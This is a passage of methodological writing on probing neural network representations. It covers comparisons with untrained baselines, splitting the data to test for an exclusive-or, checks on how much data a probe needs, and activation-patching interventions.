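If a linear probe fails, researchers can try a more expressive one and compare the gains on trained and untrained networks. In the first Othello study, switching from a linear probe to an MLP raised accuracy by 19 points on the trained network but by only one point on the random one. The MLP couldn't compute the board from whatever record of the moves the random network preserved, so training must have put the board in a form the MLP could decode. Without such a comparison, a stronger probe's success may only show what the probe itself can compute. This happened with unrestricted alignment maps, which fitted even networks with random weights.

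Researchers who suspect an exclusive-or can split the data by the second property and train a linear probe on each group. In the earlier example, a probe trained only on statements can get the label from b, and one trained only on questions can get it from b with the sign reversed. Nanda's probes for odd and even moves followed this pattern, since each also worked reasonably well on the other set once he reversed its output. If the probes fail within each group as well, the exclusive-or explanation is wrong.

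Researchers can look for information in unexpected places by applying the same probe to later tokens. In "the old man the boats", they could test whether the probe predicts the tag of "man" from the embedding of "boats" or the final period. This gives the probe access to more of the sentence, which span pooling was meant to prevent. A fair baseline therefore needs word vectors for everything up to the new position, and researchers should also probe an untrained copy of the model at the same token.

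A failed probe may also need more data. Researchers can check this by adding a weak signal for the label to the embeddings and seeing whether the same probe finds it with the same number of examples. If it doesn't, its failure on the original embeddings is only weak evidence that they lack information about the label.

A property is strictly absent from an embedding only if two inputs that differ in the property have the same embedding, like the two uses of "man". Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts to a decoder-only transformer almost always remain distinguishable by their embeddings, so a property of a prompt normally can't be strictly absent from all the prompt's embeddings taken together. For a whole prompt, "absent" can therefore only mean that a particular kind of probe can't extract the property from the available data.

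Interventions can show whether the rest of the model can extract information that a probe misses. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) points out that copying an activation from one run of a model to another tests everything the remaining layers can do with it, including non-linear steps. If the copied activation changes the answer as expected but a linear probe fails at that layer, this suggests that the information is there in an unexpected form. If copying the activation at the word has no effect but copying the one at the period does, the information the model uses is probably at the period. If neither has an effect, the model may still hold the information without using it for that answer.
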